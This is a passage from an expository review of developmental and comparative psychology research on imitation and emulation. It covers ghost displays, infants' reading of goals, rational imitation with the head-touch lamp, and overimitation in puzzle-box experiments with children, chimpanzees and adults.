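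Familiarity with the task greatly helped children learn from the ghost display but was unnecessary when a person demonstrated. Untrained children may not have realised that a flashing border meant "touch this one next", which a finger on the picture makes obvious. Children who watched a person were not copying the finger's movement, since the pictures kept changing place. Some of the advantage of a live demonstration may therefore come from showing the learner what kind of response the task requires. When the border flashed around a different picture from the one the person touched, 35% of the children were right, so the two sources of information seem to have worked best together.

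### An imagined agent

Children may also see an agent where the experimenter has tried to remove one. People readily attribute goals to shapes that start moving by themselves or seem to pursue something. If a child thinks the computer wants to find the pictures in order, the child could learn by adopting that goal, so success after a ghost display would no longer rule out goal emulation.

In a pilot study, Subiaul and Vonk told some children that the computer was alive and "like you and me", and told others that it was just a machine and that what it did didn't matter. Only the first group learned better than chance. Because the second group had a reason to ignore the display, Subiaul and colleagues repeated the experiment with fairer scripts. In one, the experimenter petted the computer and said it liked to be tickled. In the other, the experimenter explained that the computer needed power.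 Both groups did better than chance and did not differ significantly.

The children also answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether the computer was alive or acted as an agent. Their answers did not reliably predict how well they learned. The strongest correlation was 0.44, in a group of 14 children, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. It is also unclear how many of the children thought of the computer as an agent. Subiaul and colleagues concluded that they all did, because the average scores were well above zero. But the averages ranged from about 2.7 to 4.1, and children who answered at random would have scored 4.5 on average. The experiment provides little support for the idea that children learn from ghost displays by imagining an agent, but it doesn't show that they never do.

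### What disappears with the demonstrator

A ghost display removes the demonstrator's company as well as its actions, and the lack of company probably mattered for the squirrel monkeys. In two groups with a trained demonstrator, 67% of the monkeys learned to slide the door, and they moved it more often in the direction they had seen. In a group without a trained demonstrator, 54% opened it at least once, although some may have learned from the first to succeed. Of the monkeys tested in pairs, 28% opened it. None of the eight monkeys that saw the ghost display opened the door, and they were alone in a small, unfamiliar cage.

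Monkeys that saw the ghost display were therefore less successful than monkeys with a companion that gave them no information. Isolation probably made them less willing to try, since seeing the door move is unlikely to have made the task harder. Hopper and colleagues suggest that the monkeys in the groups with demonstrators learned by reproducing the movement of the door, and that company encouraged them to act. A ghost display beside a passive companion would have tested this directly, but the study did not include one.

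A demonstrator can also make an event more memorable. *Social Models Enhance Apes' Memory for Novel Events* reports an experiment in which apes watched videos of either a human hand or a mechanical claw building a tower of blocks. They later showed signs of remembering the tower built by the hand but not the one built by the claw. So an ape that fails after a ghost display may have understood what it saw and then forgotten it. Ghost displays also offer less to look at, and objects that move without a visible cause can seem physically implausible.

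Ghost displays also remove information about goals. The floating peanut experiment avoids this problem by keeping a person in the demonstration but changing the action. A peanut lay out of reach in a tube, and chimpanzees could raise it by spitting water into the tube. Some saw another chimpanzee do this, while others saw a person pour in water from a bottle. Both demonstrations helped about equally. The chimpanzees that watched the person had no spitting to copy, but they could have learned that water raises the peanut or that the person was trying to raise it.

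Video, by contrast, shows the demonstrator's actions without its physical presence. In Hopper's 2008 experiments, chimpanzees learned to operate two devices by watching footage of an unfamiliar chimpanzee, and they used the same method it did. They therefore didn't need a live demonstrator for those tasks. This does not settle whether they copied its actions, because a chimpanzee on a screen may simply hold an observer's attention better than a door that moves by itself.

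Some "ghost" displays still involve people. For the nut-cracking display in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, researchers hung a hammer from fishing line above a nut. A keeper steadied the hammer before dropping it, and an experimenter stood beside the anvil.

If learners succeed after a ghost display, and those that saw no display do worse or show no preference for the same method, then learners did not need to see the actions, though they might still use actions if they saw them. If learners fail after a ghost display but succeed after a live demonstration, the demonstrator contributed something. Before concluding that learners copied actions, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the demonstrator helped by providing company, drawing attention, aiding memory, giving information about the goal or making the task easier to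 understand. Failure after both kinds of demonstration gives almost no evidence about whether learners prefer to copy actions or reproduce results.

### Showing only the finished product

An end-product display removes the movement as well. Call, Carpenter and Tomasello used this kind of display when they left already opened tubes for chimpanzees and children, but it helped the children little. Tennie and colleagues later used eight puzzle boxes, each of which opened in two ways. Two-year-olds showed evidence of copying results on their first attempt, while the researchers could detect copying in the apes only by averaging their performance over several attempts. So the children's difficulty with the open tube was not a general inability to learn from results.

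Children can also learn from a finished object how to make something they would not think of themselves. Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017), in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, asked four- to six-year-olds to build something as tall as possible from sticks and plasticine. One group saw no example. Another watched an experimenter build a 46-centimetre tower on three legs, and a third saw only the completed tower.

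| | No example | Watched it being built | Saw only the finished tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average height of the child's tower | 17.8 cm | 28.1 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Similarity to the example, from 1 to 7 | 2.12 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Children who built a three-legged tower at least as many levels high | 0 of 23 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 27 |

Children who saw an example built taller towers that looked more like the example, and also seeing the actions made no detectable difference to height or similarity. The extra height alone could mean that the example encouraged them to aim higher. The similarity ratings are better evidence that they copied the design, especially since the raters did not know the hypotheses. Too few children made full copies for that result to show much by itself, although a few more built smaller three-legged towers.

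This matters for the dispute over whether emulation is accurate enough to pass on techniques that learners could not invent alone. None of the children given no example built the three-legged design, and neither did any of the 17 in an earlier pilot. Adults have invented it in similar experiments, so individuals can invent it alone, though children of this age usually do not.

The tower also suited emulation because its legs, joints and levels remained visible. An observer can't tell from an open tube whether someone twisted or pulled it, or from an unlocked phone which numbers someone entered. Reindl and colleagues distinguish tasks like theirs, in which the actions are physically connected to the product, from tasks that depend on an arbitrary sequence, where learners have to pay more attention to what the demonstrator does.

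## Infant experiments on reading the goal behind an action

These experiments test whether infants treat an action as a means to a goal. In some, the infant sees only a result, such as a finished tower, and not the actions that produced it. In others, the infant watches a failed attempt, such as an adult struggling with a stuck lid, so an infant who copies exactly will fail too. In still others, the action works, but the adult does it by accident or in an odd way that circumstances may have forced.

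### Failed attempts

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five specially built objects. One was a dumbbell-shaped toy that came apart with a hard pull on both ends. The others were a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it with, a nylon loop and a prong to hang it on, a string of beads and a cylinder to drop it into, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg.

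Ten children watched a man complete each action three times. Ten others saw him try each action three times and fail. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell and then the other, or he dropped the loop to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. He did not look or sound disappointed. For comparison, ten children saw him handle the objects for just as long without trying to do anything in particular, and ten saw no demonstration.

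The children who had seen only failures completed 80% of the actions, compared with 76% for those who had seen successes and 20% to 24% for the two comparison groups. They took about five seconds, compared with four for the children who had seen successes, so they do not seem to have relied on long trial and error.

Meltzoff had not planned for children to copy the aimless handling, in which the man, for instance, pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards or slid the loop along the top of a screen. But nine of the ten children who saw it copied at least one of these pointless acts, while only two of the other thirty children produced any. So children of the same age copied movements when they could see no further goal.

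Meltzoff also tested whether the path of the movement alone was enough to suggest how it should end. Thirty more children watched a mechanical device whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled, and slipped off as fingers would, and another thirty watched a woman do the same. Both displays held the children's attention, but 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the woman and only 10% after watching the machine. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals.

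The conclusion about objects is probably too broad. The machine was a small box with two arms, and infants may treat a more lifelike machine differently. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, a 2024 review, reports that infants from 6.5 months can identify the goals of a humanoid robot. Meltzoff also didn't show any children the machine succeeding, so they might have learned little from it even if it had succeeded.

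Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, questioned whether even the human demonstrations required children to infer an intention. In a failed attempt, the beads touch the rim of the cylinder, and this contact alone may suggest that they go inside. The researchers repeated the experiment with forty 19-month-olds and added a group that saw the objects before and after each action, but with the action hidden by a screen. They also recorded each infant's first action, since an infant can try several things in 20 seconds.

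| What the infants saw | Actions completed in 20 seconds, Meltzoff | Actions completed in 20 seconds, Huang and colleagues | Completed as the first thing the infant did, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed actions | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Objects before and after only | not tested | 48% | 26% |
| Aimless handling | 20% | 25% | 12% |

Infants who saw the objects only before and after the action did about as well over 20 seconds as infants who saw failed attempts. In a second experiment, infants who had only seen the relevant parts in contact also did about as well. This is a serious problem for Meltzoff's interpretation that infants infer the goal, because seeing two parts in contact doesn't show what anyone was trying to do. The infants' first actions are also a problem for this interpretation, since an infant who had inferred the goal would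 have had little reason to try something else first.

But the groups were small, and the infants who saw the objects before and after did not differ reliably from those who saw aimless handling either. Infants can also reach the same result in different ways, and those behind the screen had seen the beads in the cylinder, while the failed-attempt group had not. Whatever the infants learned from the failed attempts, only 6% of their first actions copied them.

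Age also affects the result. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, note that Bellagamba and Tomasello obtained Meltzoff's result at 18 months but not at 12, while Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn obtained it at 15. Twelve-month-olds may understand goals and still do badly on the task, because they have to imagine and then produce a result they have never seen.

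### Accidents and endpoints

In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) kept the result the same and varied whether the adult seemed to act on purpose. Twenty infants watched two-step actions that made something interesting happen. The adult said "There!" after some actions, as if they were deliberate, and "Woops!" after others, as if they were accidents. The infants copied almost twice as many of the deliberate ones. An infant who copied whatever came before an interesting result would have copied both kinds equally. The words may explain some of the difference, though, because an infant could learn that "Woops!" goes with things to avoid without understanding what an accident is.

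*Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005) describes an experiment in which an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. The mouse moved the same way for all infants, but for some it ended up in a toy house, and for others there was no house. At both ages, infants who saw the house usually just put the mouse inside, without the hopping or the noises. Infants who saw no house copied both. The researchers proposed that infants saw the hopping as a way of reaching the house when there was one, and as the goal itself when there wasn't. A simpler possibility is that infants found the house more interesting than the hopping and went straight to it.

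Seeing an adult's goal can also help infants learn to use a tool. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes an experiment with seventy 16-month-olds. Infants of this age do not spontaneously use a rake to fetch a toy that isn't touching it. Some saw an adult pick up the rake and pull in a toy car. Others first saw the adult try and fail to reach the car and say "I can't get it". According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool if they had first seen the adult's intention.

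Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, tracked the eyes of 104 12-month-olds while an experimenter took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on. Infants' copying was related to whether they looked at the pig's head before the hat reached it. General cognitive development explained part of this relationship, so some infants may have been more advanced at both.

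### The head touch

None of these experiments shows that infants consider why an adult chose one means over another. Researchers have mostly studied that question with a lamp that lights up when pressed. In *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, Meltzoff (1988) showed 14-month-olds six actions, including leaning forward to press the lamp with the forehead. A week later, eight of twelve infants tried this themselves, while none in the control groups did.

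György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király asked why infants would use their heads to press the lamp when a hand works just as well. In an experiment published in 2002, they showed 27 infants aged 14 months a woman pressing the lamp with her head. For some infants, her hands lay free on the table. For the others, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with her hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. The researchers called this rational imitation.

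Their explanation relies on the principle of rational action, the assumption that agents pursue their goals by the most efficient means their circumstances allow. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, calls this reasoning in infants teleological, meaning that it explains an action by its outcome. An infant who knows the circumstances can predict the action from the goal or work out the goal from the action. Mathematical models of inverse planning later made this idea precise.

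By this reasoning, the infant in the lamp experiment sees that the woman wants the light on and considers what she could have used to do it. If her hands are holding a blanket, her head is the best thing available, but the infant has no blanket to hold and can use a hand. If her hands are free, using her head is a strange choice, so she presumably had some reason for it, and the infant tries it too. An infant who reasoned like this would drop a demonstrator's method when changed circumstances made it unnecessary, but would keep an odd method that might have a hidden advantage.

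Every infant in the original experiment touched the lamp with a hand, including those who copied the head touch. The 69% is therefore the share who tried the head touch at all, and it doesn't show that they preferred copying the action to reaching the goal in their own way. Later researchers also counted it as a head touch if the infant's head came within 10 centimetres of the lamp.

Schwier and colleagues tested the same idea with a toy dog and a house. An adult made the dog enter through the chimney, either because the door was locked or even though it was open. The door was always open when the infants had their turn. Of the sixteen 12-month-olds who had seen the open door, 81% used the chimney at least once, compared with 44% of the sixteen who had seen the locked door. Most infants in both groups also used the door, and those who used both in one trial always used the door first.

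This is useful evidence for rational imitation because the adult's hands and posture were the same in both conditions. But the groups did not differ significantly on the first trial, and the overall effect came mainly from the second, after the infants had seen the demonstration again. Infants may also have found the door more interesting when they had just seen it change from locked to open.

### Blankets and posture

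The blanket that occupied the woman's hands also covered her whole upper body, and Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that this strange sight drew infants' attention away from her head. They tested 58 infants. Their versions of the original conditions gave nearly the same result as before, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the woman's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied.

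In a new condition, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant without using her hands, for example by kicking. By the time she pressed the lamp, the infant was used to the blanket and had had plenty of time to notice that her hands were unavailable. The rational account predicts little copying in this condition, but 73% of the infants copied the head touch, significantly more than when the blanket was new.

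Another new condition left the adult's hands free but put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table. Copying fell to 53%, as distraction would predict, but this rate did not differ significantly from the rate in either original condition. The evidence for distraction is therefore uneven. The result with the familiar blanket is hard to reconcile with rational imitation, although infants may also have become more willing to try unusual movements after five minutes with someone who kicked the ball instead of throwing it. Beisert and colleagues did not report where the infants were looking. Other studies of children under two, cited by Sieber and colleagues, found no correlation between how long infants watched an action and whether they copied it. That does not rule out distraction, since an infant can look at an action without taking in its important part.

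Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that posture was responsible. To press a lamp with their heads, infants usually have to steady themselves with their hands on the table. A demonstrator with free hands does the same, so the movement resembles one the infant can perform. They argued that seeing such a movement activates the infant's own motor programme, a process they called motor resonance. When the demonstrator is clutching a blanket, the movement resembles the infant's less.

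To separate posture from constraint, researchers had an adult keep her hands occupied but on the table, each resting on a ball. Infants often copied her head touch. They copied it less when she held her free hands in the air, or when a large button held the blanket and her free hands hung underneath. Beisert and colleagues replied that raised hands and a strange outfit are distracting too, and that motor resonance can't explain why infants copied the adult in the familiar blanket, whose hands were never on the table.

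Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, defended the rational account against another study by Paulus's group. They argued that the button was a poor test because infants might not have understood that a button can hold up a blanket, or might have forgotten about the adult's hands. The adult had shown that she could use her hands, for instance by moving her chair, but they were out of sight when she pressed the lamp.

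In another condition, she pressed the lamp with her hand and nothing happened, then lit it with her head. Infants still copied the head touch less than in the original condition with free hands. Buttelmann and Zmyj pointed out that the infants received the lamp switched off, so they may have tried it by hand and decided it was broken. They also wrote that the rational account makes no clear prediction here, because the adult and the infant faced the same constraint. But an infant who wants the light on and has just seen a hand fail and a head succeed has an excellent reason to copy the head touch, and if the account does not predict even that, it is difficult to test.

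Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, added the conceptual objection that infants have none of the abilities the proposed reasoning requires: knowing what the adult was able to do, relating her body parts to their own, and thinking about what she could have done instead. For example, when researchers asked children to choose a helper, such as a tall or a short person to fetch something from a high cupboard, two-and-a-half-year-olds had difficulty, and only at five could children reason adequately about what each person was able to do. This makes explicit reasoning by a one-year-old unlikely. But infants might notice that someone's hands are busy long before they can use such knowledge to choose a helper.

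### Natural pedagogy and a missing difference

Király, Csibra and Gergely later revised the original explanation. In a new experiment with 34 infants, 65% copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 24% when her hands were covered. The pattern was much weaker when she neither spoke to the infants nor looked at them. This fits the theory of natural pedagogy, according to which infants take ostensive cues, such as eye contact or hearing their name, as a sign that an adult is showing them something worth learning. On the revised account, infants use these cues together with emulation and their understanding of how an action breaks down into parts, and the selective copying may not be due to imitation itself.

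Cognition and Culture's *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation* rejects the view that people have an evolved mechanism for copying cultural actions movement by movement. It argues that learners do not reproduce movements exactly, even when they cannot see what a step contributes to the result. The behavior of infants who touch the lamp with both head and hand is consistent with this view, since they vary the action they saw.

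Ostensive cues increase copying, but infants need not recognise them as teaching. *The development of social learning*, a 2024 review, describes experiments in which infants copied more when an adult called their name before acting, and 18-month-olds copied a sequence better when such signals marked where its parts began and ended. Infants may therefore use the cues to know when to pay attention, without inferring anything from them about why the adult acts.

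Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, expected to find rational imitation but did not. They tested 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 at home or day care, after delays of about 28 and 10 minutes respectively. Infants clearly learned from the demonstration, since 46% copied the head touch, while only 2 of 41 infants who had not seen it produced it. Whether the adult's hands were visible made no difference to how often infants copied the act.

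| Experiment | Copied with hands free | Copied with hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 69% | 21% |
| Király, Csibra and Gergely | 65% | 24% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces added | 53% | not tested |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | not tested | 73% |
| Heimann and colleagues, both settings | 46% | 46% |

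With 63 infants, the result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 25 percentage points, but a difference as large as the original 48 points is unlikely. The result also counts against the rival explanations, because the blanket covering the adult's torso should have distracted the infants, and keeping her hands off the table should have reduced motor resonance.

Heimann and colleagues suggest that they may have found no difference between free and occupied hands because the adult did not act cold. In their experiments she covered her hands without shivering or explaining why. But Paulus and colleagues also left out the pretence and still found a difference. Norbert Zmyj and others found one in 12-month-olds without verbal cues, though only when the adult's hands were tied to the table, and found none in 9-month-olds. Weaker ostensive cues could also explain the result of Heimann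 and colleagues, but then infants should have copied less overall. They copied about as often as in the two studies by Gergely and Király's group, where the combined rate was 44%.

Several research groups have reproduced the original difference, including some that reject the original explanation, but it does not appear reliably. There is good evidence that infants about a year old will try an unusual method they have seen an adult use. It is unclear whether they do so less often when the adult was constrained because they understand the constraint, because the scene distracts them, or because of the adult's posture.

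### Chimpanzees and dogs

Subiaul describes a version of the infant experiment for chimpanzees raised among people. A human operated a device by sitting on it, kicking it or pressing it with the head, with hands either free or holding something. The chimpanzees copied the unusual action 42% of the time when the human's hands were free and 17% when they were occupied. This resembles the infants' pattern, but the difference was only marginally significant on the first trial and disappeared on the second. When the human's hands were free, the chimpanzees copied sitting half the time and the head press only 19% of the time. Similar tests of apes without this upbringing were almost all negative, with orangutans a possible exception.

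Other experiments cast doubt on whether the chimpanzees were considering what the human could do. Paulus cites five experiments by Vonk and Subiaul in which chimpanzees could ask either of two people to move a tray of food towards them. One person's arms or feet were restrained or out of sight. The chimpanzees did not reliably ask the person who could help.

Friederike Range and colleagues tested dogs with a rod that released food when pulled, which dogs normally do with their mouths. In 2007 they reported that dogs copied a demonstrator dog's use of its paw more often when the demonstrator's mouth was free than when it held a ball. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in 2011 and offered the simpler explanation that the ball in the demonstrator's mouth had distracted the dogs from its paw.

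## Puzzle boxes: children copy steps that do nothing

An infant who copies an adult by pressing a lamp with its head is using an odd action that still turns on the lamp. In puzzle-box experiments, the demonstration includes steps that don't help get the reward, and the box is often transparent so that the learner can see that they have no effect. A learner who wants only the reward should skip these steps.

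### The opaque box and the transparent box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, Horner and Whiten (2005) used two boxes that differed only in whether the walls were opaque or clear. Each box had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. The front hole led to a sloping tube with a reward at the bottom. A barrier inside the box stopped a tool inserted through the top hole from reaching the tube. The tube was black in both boxes, so learners could never see the reward.

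A human demonstrator hit the bolt three times with a metal rod, removed the bolt, and pushed the rod into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. The demonstrator then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Only the actions on the front of the box were necessary. An observer could see the rod hit the barrier in the transparent box, but could not tell from the opaque box that the earlier actions were unnecessary.

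Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six, living at a sanctuary in Uganda, watched three demonstrations before their first turn and another before each of the next two. Half started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, they repeated the procedure with the other box. Sixteen Scottish nursery children aged three and four followed the same procedure, with stickers as rewards. Horner and Whiten calculated the share of each learner's rod insertions, across both holes, that went into the useless top one.

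| Median share of insertions into the useless hole | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees that started with the transparent box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who started with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who started with the transparent box | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box used the top hole more than half the time, then almost stopped once they could see inside. Those that started with the transparent box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one, so they seem to have applied what they had learned from the first box. The children used the top hole most of the time with both boxes.

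The chimpanzees probably understood why the top hole was useless. In later tests, they had to choose between two rakes, only one of which could bring in food, so guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. They chose correctly in a median of 80% of trials when the other rake would have missed the food, and in 75% when a clear barrier blocked one rake.

It is less clear that the chimpanzees imitated the demonstrator when they used the opaque box. Every chimpanzee saw a demonstration, so we can't know how often one would have poked a rod into the top hole out of curiosity. Horner and Whiten also pointed out that chimpanzees tended to open the door the way they had seen, by lifting or sliding it. But as with other two-action tests, they could have learned this from the movement of the door. They did not reliably copy how the demonstrator removed the bolt, and most found they could slip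 the rod through a gap behind it.

The children copied the methods for both the bolt and the door almost perfectly. In a pilot study, children had said they thought the game was about copying. So in the main experiment, the experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room. They still copied the useless steps, and usually put the bolt and door back before calling the experimenter, which hid the evidence of their copying. The full sequence led to the sticker just as the shorter one did, so copying only lost them a little time.

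### From toddlers to adults

Younger children copy fewer useless steps. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes a study in which children of 16 to 21 months rarely overimitated. McGuigan and Whiten (2009), in *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning*, tested children of 23 and 30 months with opaque and transparent boxes. At both ages and with both boxes, the children most often performed only the necessary actions. With the opaque box, they could not have seen which steps to leave out. They may have gone straight to the part of the box that had produced the reward, or forgotten the earlier steps.

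McGuigan and Whiten contrast these toddlers with the three- and five-year-olds in their earlier studies, who copied both useless and necessary actions, though the three-year-olds did so less consistently. *Optimizing imitation* (Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment in which children saw only the demonstrator's hands on video. Five-year-olds overimitated, while three-year-olds were more likely to copy only the necessary actions.

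Adults overimitate too, often copying useless tool actions even though this makes them less efficient (McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook, 2012). In some laboratory studies, adults copied more of these actions than children did. But an adult who watches an experimenter carefully do something pointless may conclude that the experiment is about copying it.

To remove this suspicion, Whiten, Allan and colleagues placed a transparent puzzle box among the games in a science area at Edinburgh Zoo (*Social Learning in the Real-World*, 2016). When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor removed the bolt, poked the tool into the top hole, then used the front hole to retrieve a laminated note. She laughed at the note, put it back and moved on to another game. She and a colleague then secretly watched what the visitor did.

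Of 100 people who saw this demonstration, 84 performed some or all of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of 121 who had not seen it. Children aged four to nine, children aged 10 to 15, and adults did not differ significantly. Everyone said afterwards that they had not realised they were in an experiment, and had taken the demonstrator for an ordinary visitor.

Visitors were not randomly assigned to groups, because some joined the control group by reaching the box before the demonstration could start. The researchers also recorded only people who retrieved the note, and they knew who had seen the demonstration. These problems are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The study is good evidence that pleasing an experimenter is not the only reason people overimitate. But visitors to a games area were in no particular hurry, and they may have thought the bolt was part of the game.

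### Mistaking deliberate steps for necessary ones

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed that children overimitate because they misunderstand how the box works. When a child sees an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, the child automatically assumes that the action is necessary. This assumption is usually useful, because children are surrounded by objects whose workings they can't see. But if the adult includes a useless step, the child comes to believe that the object requires it.

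If this is right, children should overimitate even when they are trying to be efficient. Lyons and colleagues tested this with 63 children aged three to five. They first trained the children to spot useless actions. For instance, an experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. The experimenter asked which actions had been necessary, praised correct answers and corrected mistakes. After training on eight familiar containers, the children watched the experimenter take a toy turtle from an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again adding a useless step. The experimenter told them they could get the turtle out however they wanted, and left the room.

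The children overimitated on all three objects. Their odds of performing the useless step were about 5, 22 and 147 times those of 62 children who had the same training but saw no demonstration, depending on the object. Children who had done best at identifying useless actions in training were just as likely to overimitate as the rest.

The children did not copy every detail. One useless step was rotating a metal basket, which some children saw the experimenter do with an awkward handle near the centre. Of those who copied the step, 78% found an easier way to turn the basket. Lyons and colleagues inferred from this that the children cared about efficiency and so must have thought the rotation was necessary. This result also means that much of what the experiment counted as overimitation was closer to emulation, since the children reproduced a change in the object using their own movements.

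Next, the researchers pretended that the experiment was over. The experimenter gave each child a prize, then pretended to remember that an assistant might have forgotten to put the turtles back. The experimenter said another child was about to arrive and asked for help checking the objects. The children did not overimitate significantly less than before on two of the objects. On the third, they overimitated significantly less, but still performed the useless step four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

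This is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than it seems. The children had already opened the same objects themselves, mostly with the useless step, so they may have repeated what had worked. People in a hurry often reuse a familiar method even when a shorter one is available.

In another experiment, the researchers warned 29 children that the demonstrator might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", told them to leave out anything like that, and reminded them just before their turn. The children overimitated about as often as those in the first experiment. This is the best evidence for the theory, since a child who knew that a step was useless would have had permission to omit it. But each child used only one of two objects, leaving about 15 children per object, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the warning.

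The same children also saw an object with two halves. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and took a turtle from the other. Children were more likely to copy the useless action when a connector joined the halves than when a gap separated them. According to Lyons and colleagues, children know that one object cannot mechanically affect another without contact, so they could not interpret the action across the gap as necessary. This counts against the idea that children copy whatever they see. However, children might have ignored the separate half because it no longer seemed to be part of the task.

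### Children who know the step is silly

Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014, *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*) used simpler tasks that children were unlikely to misunderstand. They showed 94 children aged five to eight how to get toys out of boxes, build a tower of blocks and make a paper fan. Each demonstration included a useless action, such as stroking the top of a box twice. The experimenter then named the goal and asked the child to achieve it as quickly as possible.

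Even so, 62% of the children copied at least one useless action. Those who watched a live demonstrator copied an average of 2.9 out of five, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video. Afterwards, the children rated actions on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. On average, they rated the useless actions about 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than the necessary ones. Children who had copied an action tended to rate it sillier than children who had left it out, although this difference was only marginally significant.

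If children copied useless actions because they thought the actions were necessary, we would expect the opposite. The children gave their ratings after their own attempts, so some may have realised that an action was useless only after trying it, though this is an unlikely explanation for stroking a box. Marsh and colleagues suggest that misunderstanding may matter more for children under five, and social motives for older ones. Those motives could include following an apparent rule or getting along with the demonstrator.

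Children also overimitate less consistently than would be expected if the process were automatic. In *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, 58% of children copied a useless action after an individual demonstration and 49% after a joint one, a difference that was not significant. In *Rational over-imitation*, Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers consider material costs and copy useless actions selectively. A child who believed an action was necessary would have to accept the cost or give up the reward.

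Other experiments have tested what happens when children also see a more efficient method. Speidel and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Stefanie Hoehl and others in which children stopped copying useless actions after a second demonstrator left them out. The children may have first believed the actions were necessary, and the second demonstration could have corrected that belief. In a 2018 study by Hanna Schleihauf and others, children who saw the efficient method first did not adopt the useless actions when they saw them later. This is harder to explain if children automatically treat every deliberate action as necessary.

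Some evidence still suggests that uncertainty about how things work increases overimitation. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* reports that children aged four to seven copied more when the box was opaque. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021) asked 131 nine- and ten-year-olds to get a small bucket out of a bottle, which they could do by bending a pipe-cleaner into a hook. Children who had failed on their own before the demonstration were more likely to copy a useless step than those who had succeeded.

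Children were also more likely to copy the useless step when the demonstrator used the pipe-cleaner for both steps than when the useless step involved string. Frick and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a useful tool makes anything done with it look useful. But the useless steps also differed in other ways. In one, the demonstrator made a loop at the top of the pipe-cleaner, which a child could mistake for a handle. In the other, the demonstrator laid string around the bottom of the bottle, which looks less likely to help.

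A weaker version of the causal account avoids some of these difficulties. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a proposal that children assume every action is somehow relevant and copy them all at first, but may leave some out later. A child following this strategy only needs to suspect that the adult had a reason for using the top hole, not believe that it releases the sticker. The child could drop the step after seeing someone succeed without it, which fits the 2014 result better than a fixed belief does.

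### Remembering the steps

None of these accounts readily explains why toddlers overimitate less than older children. Speidel and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the reason. Useless steps usually make a demonstration longer, so a young child may leave steps out because there are too many to remember.

To test this, they built a box with two setups, each demonstrated in four steps. In one setup, the first two steps removed parts to unlock an inner chamber containing a felt star. In the other, the chamber was already unlocked, so removing similar parts did nothing. The third step was to move the chamber with a stick, although moving it by hand was easier, and the fourth was to take out the star. Children aged two to five watched the steps on video, and the researchers compared those younger than three and a half with those older.

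The older children copied more of the steps in both versions. The proportion of steps copied did not differ significantly between the version with necessary steps and the version with useless ones. So overimitation may increase over these years largely because children get better at copying any sequence of four steps. In the version with useless steps, younger children tended to open the box in their own ways more often, though this difference was not statistically significant. Speidel and colleagues think the younger children had forgotten the demonstration, rather than worked out which steps were useless.

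They describe two earlier experiments that support this explanation. Andrew Simpson and Kevin Riggs found that children remembered fewer actions after a delay, and were more likely to forget the useless one than the one that produced the reward. Subiaul and Schilder had a demonstrator touch pictures in a particular order, tapping one of them twice for no reason. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to copy both the order and the extra tap when there were two pictures than when there were three.

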